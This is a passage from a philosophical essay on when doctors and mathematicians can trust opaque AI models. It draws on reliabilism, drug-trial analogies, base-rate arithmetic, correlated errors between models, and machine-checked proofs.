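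People still need some way to tell that a process is reliable, and the theory gives four grounds:

- **Verification and validation.** Developers check that the software does what they designed it to do, and that its results are right on data from outside the training set.
- **Robustness.** Small changes in the data or the assumptions shouldn't change the result much.
- **History.** People look at where similar methods have succeeded and failed.
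- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists help to design the model and judge whether its results make sense.

Durán and Jongsma think a model's reliability can justify a doctor in believing its forecast, but the doctor still has to decide with the patient whether to act on it. This makes their position more modest than the comparison with experts suggests, because people go to an oncologist for advice as well as forecasts.

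Theunissen and Browning agree that these grounds are essential but say they mostly concern what engineers do in the laboratory. Google's eye system would have done well on several of them and still failed in clinics. Theunissen and Browning propose an "institutional explanation", in which the people who built and installed a model tell doctors what it is for, which patients they trained it on, how they consulted its future users and who is checking it now. This doesn't require knowing how the network reaches its conclusions. For example, a doctor using a program that detects skin cancer would benefit from knowing that the developers trained it mainly on light-skinned people.

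### Borrowing the methods of drug testing

Alex John London argued that doctors should test models as they test drugs. In *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, Ratti and Zuchowski (2026) try to work out what that would involve. They start from London and Jonathan Kimmelman's idea that drug research produces both a molecule and information about the dose, timing and kinds of patient for which it helps. Outside those conditions, the same drug may be useless or harmful.

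Ratti and Zuchowski want developers to assemble similar information for each model. It should cover the conditions in which the model works (who uses it, on what equipment, with what data), how well it performs overall and in subgroups of patients, and what its output is for. They separate the claim that a model is reliable where its developers tested it from the claim, often confused with it, that the model will be reliable somewhere new. A doctor has to judge whether it will be reliable in a new setting by comparing that setting with the old one, much as doctors compare a patient with the people in a drug trial.

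In 2020 researchers reported that a model could recognise 32 types of cancer, with 95% to 100% accuracy, from traces of microbes in the DNA of tumour samples. In 2023 other researchers found serious errors in the data. The original team had classed some DNA as non-human partly because it didn't match a standard human genome, but tumour DNA is full of mutations and often doesn't match. The databases used to identify the microbes also contained mislabelled human DNA. Some of the microbes that the model relied on had never been found in people before, and some were known only from extreme environments.

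Ratti and Zuchowski conclude that good records of how a model was built and tested make transparency "redundant", but their own example suggests otherwise. The strange microbes were a clue only because people could see which ones the model relied on. If the model had reported only a type of cancer, biologists would have had one less reason to be suspicious.

Their account of the asthma rule is only half convincing for a similar reason. They say researchers should record that the data reflected existing treatment, rather than switch to a simpler model. But the Pittsburgh researchers had recorded that in the 1990s and still needed a readable model to find out which patients were in danger.

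### What a track record is worth

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 candidate drugs, of which 10% work. A model flags 80% of those that work and 5% of the rest. It therefore flags 80 useful drugs and 45 useless ones, so the share of flagged drugs that work is:

80 ÷ (80 + 45) = 64%

That is a good record, since a drug picked at random has only a 10% chance of working. But a chemist who relies on it for a new kind of drug assumes that nothing important has changed. If the model gives false alarms twice as often on unfamiliar molecules, it flags 90 useless drugs instead of 45, and the share falls to 47%. The share also falls if useful drugs are rarer in the new group, even if the model is as good as ever at telling them apart:

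| For every 1,000 candidates | Flagged, and work | Flagged, but don't work | Share of flagged drugs that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar: 10% work, 5% false alarms | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 10% work, 10% false alarms | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 1% work, 5% false alarms | 8 | about 50 | 14% |
| 1% work, 10% false alarms | 8 | 99 | 7% |

The chemist might not notice for some time if the share of flagged drugs that work fell from 64% to 47%. Twelve successes in the first 20 tests would be unremarkable at either rate. After 100 tests the difference would usually be clear. A laboratory can run 100 tests on bacteria in a few days, but testing 100 drugs on patients would take many years.

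All of this also applies to a human expert with the same hit rate and false alarms. A good expert, though, may realise that a case is unlike any they have seen, and say so. Some models' outputs can serve as a similar warning, as the halicin network's low scores for the tuberculosis library did. Other models give wrong answers with high confidence, like the image software that classified a cat as guacamole. Ratti and Zuchowski want models to report how uncertain they are, which would help if someone had also checked those reports on unfamiliar cases.

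A chemist could also get a second opinion from another model. If that model were just as accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first model's, it would also flag 64 of the 80 useful drugs and only about 2 of the 45 useless ones. Among the drugs that both models flagged, 97% would work. But if the second model simply copied the first, it would flag all 125 drugs, and still only 64% of them would work.

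Goldman points out that a guru's followers, however many there are, add no evidence by repeating what the guru says if they would have repeated it whether or not it was true. Models can have the same problem without copying one another if they were trained on the same records. In the pneumonia project, the rules, the logistic regression and probably the neural network all made the same mistake about asthma. A hospital that treated this as agreement among three experts would have become more confident in a dangerous mistake.

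### Colleagues who can follow the reasons

If a human expert is biased or careless, other experts can examine the arguments. Hardwig thinks bias matters less among colleagues because "they will be found out". An oncologist asked for a second opinion can read the notes and point out that the dose is wrong for someone with damaged kidneys. Nobody can review an opaque model's reasoning this way, so a doctor can reject its conclusion but can't find the step where it went wrong.

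Colleagues are less reliable at catching errors than this suggests. Aberdein mentions that Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879 and that no one found the flaw for eleven years, although mathematicians could read every line. Surgeons could likewise read the reasons for radical mastectomy for decades, and most were persuaded.

A better reply is that colleagues can examine the test instead of the model. Hardwig's chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence. For the prostate label, it ends with the people who compared men who received the drugs with men who did not. They have evidence that men with a negative label gained little from the drugs, which is what a patient needs to know, although they have no evidence about what the software found in any one man's biopsy. Other statisticians could repeat their analysis.

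This reply works only if somebody has done such a test. If a model recommends a drug that no one has tried for the patient's illness, its developers can vouch for the training method and for past results on other questions, but no one in the chain has evidence about the drug's effect on that illness. If the developers have only off-policy evaluation, they may be relying on a handful of old records of treatment that happened to match the model's advice.

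### Questions and accountability

Patients can question a human expert, though Hardwig thinks they gain less from it than they might hope, because often only an expert can tell whether a patient's objection is good. Doctors lose more than patients do when they can't question a model, because they know enough to judge the answers. Running the model again with one fact changed would show them whether that fact affected the recommendation, but not whether it should have.

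Unlike a model, a surgeon can also care about their reputation, and one who keeps harming patients may lose the right to operate. Theunissen and Browning quote Helen Nissenbaum's observation that patients agree to delicate surgery because they trust the institution of medicine, with its long training, certification and peer oversight, and not because a consent form has reassured them.

The company that sells a model can be sued, and a hospital can stop using the model. But the threat of a lawsuit gives the company a reason to test the model well before selling it, whereas the threat of losing a licence gives a surgeon a reason to take care with every patient. Once the model is sold, nobody at the company is paying attention to the particular patient, so the doctor has to, and the experiments with misleading advice suggest that doctors often fail to.

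### Mistakes that people wouldn't make

Doctors have a fair idea of how other doctors make mistakes, such as by getting tired or settling too soon on a common illness. Models can go wrong in ways nobody would think to look for. Ratti and Zuchowski cite programs that seemed to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays but relied partly on how the patients were positioned, which differed between the collections of images used for training. They also imagine a program that diagnoses Covid from symptoms such as loss of smell. It would become less accurate as the virus changed and caused different symptoms. A doctor who had heard about the new variants could adjust, but if nobody knew which symptoms the program relied on, nobody could predict that it would fail.

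A model's unusual mistakes can be useful, because if the model and a doctor tend to go wrong on different patients, many of their errors will show up as disagreements. In the earlier example, where the model was right 80% of the time and the doctor 60%, both were wrong in only 8% of cases. If a specialist could settle every disagreement correctly, accuracy would rise to 92%. But someone has to be able to settle them, which is easier for a radiotherapy plan than for a dose of vasopressin.

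A fixed model is also more consistent than a person. It usually gives the same answer to the same input, so researchers can run it on thousands of old cases and look for patterns in its mistakes, which they can't do with a tired doctor. But doctors in 300 different hospitals will make different mistakes, and some will notice what others have missed. If all 300 hospitals use the same model, the mistakes it makes consistently will affect patients in all of them.

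### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematicians have found a way to use an opaque machine without relying on its track record. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, explain it using the four-colour theorem, which Appel and Haken proved by computer. Tymoczko thought that believing the theorem meant relying on a fact about equipment, namely that carefully written programs usually give true results. The philosopher Tyler Burge disagreed, because Appel and Haken knew exactly what their program did at each step, and it did what they would have done with enough time. Burge compared relying on it to relying on one's memory of having proved something that morning.

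Burge did not extend this to a genius whose reasoning nobody can follow. An excellent record would give people good reason to believe the genius, but Duede and Davey say it would not give them mathematical knowledge. They say the same of neural networks. Even if a network had never been wrong about whether a map needs more than four colours, its answers about new maps would not be proof.

This changes if the machine also writes out a proof, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Suppose a machine classifies 8,051 as not prime. If it also outputs the factors 83 and 97, anyone can multiply them to check the answer instead of trusting the machine. For a long proof, a separate program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by an accepted rule. People understand the checker completely, so Duede and Davey argue that people can know a theorem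 is true even if an opaque machine found the proof and it is too long for anyone to read.

In 2005, mathematicians put the proof of the four-colour theorem into a form that the checker Coq could verify, but there is still no proof that a person can read to see why the theorem is true (Cook, *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof*, 2026). *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) predicts that AI will soon produce proofs too intricate for anyone to understand in a lifetime, because its training rewards proofs that pass the checker, whether or not people can read them. Mathematicians would lack the understanding that a readable proof gives, but they would have just as much reason to believe the theorem.

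### How near a trial comes to a proof checker

Like a proof checker, a randomised trial uses a method that people understand, and it can test a treatment wherever the idea came from. If halicin went through large trials and cured infections, doctors could ignore the network that picked it. Burge's distinction also matters less in medicine. Trusting a genius's record gives a mathematician something weaker than a proof, but doctors never have a proof that a drug works, so they aren't giving one up.

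A trial's result is much less certain than a checked proof, though. The proof covers every map, whereas a trial gives an average for the people who took part, and that average may partly reflect chance. Repeating the trial makes a fluke much less likely but can't rule it out. A result can also go out of date, as the prostate result may have now that radiotherapy doses are higher. Both methods can give a correct answer to the wrong question. A proof checker doesn't test whether the formal statement of a theorem matches what mathematicians meant, and a trial that measures the spread of cancer may not show whether patients live longer.

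Trials are also slow, and the prostate trial needed about 15 years of follow-up. A checker can go through the proof a machine attaches to each theorem, but no model can attach a trial to each recommendation. The comparison with checked proofs therefore works best for a drug, because later patients get the same molecule that the trial tested. It works less well for a label, because the trial tested how men with that label fared on average, not whether the software had read a particular man's slide correctly. It works worst for a combination of drugs that a model chose for one person, because a trial can test the model's advice in general but not that combination.
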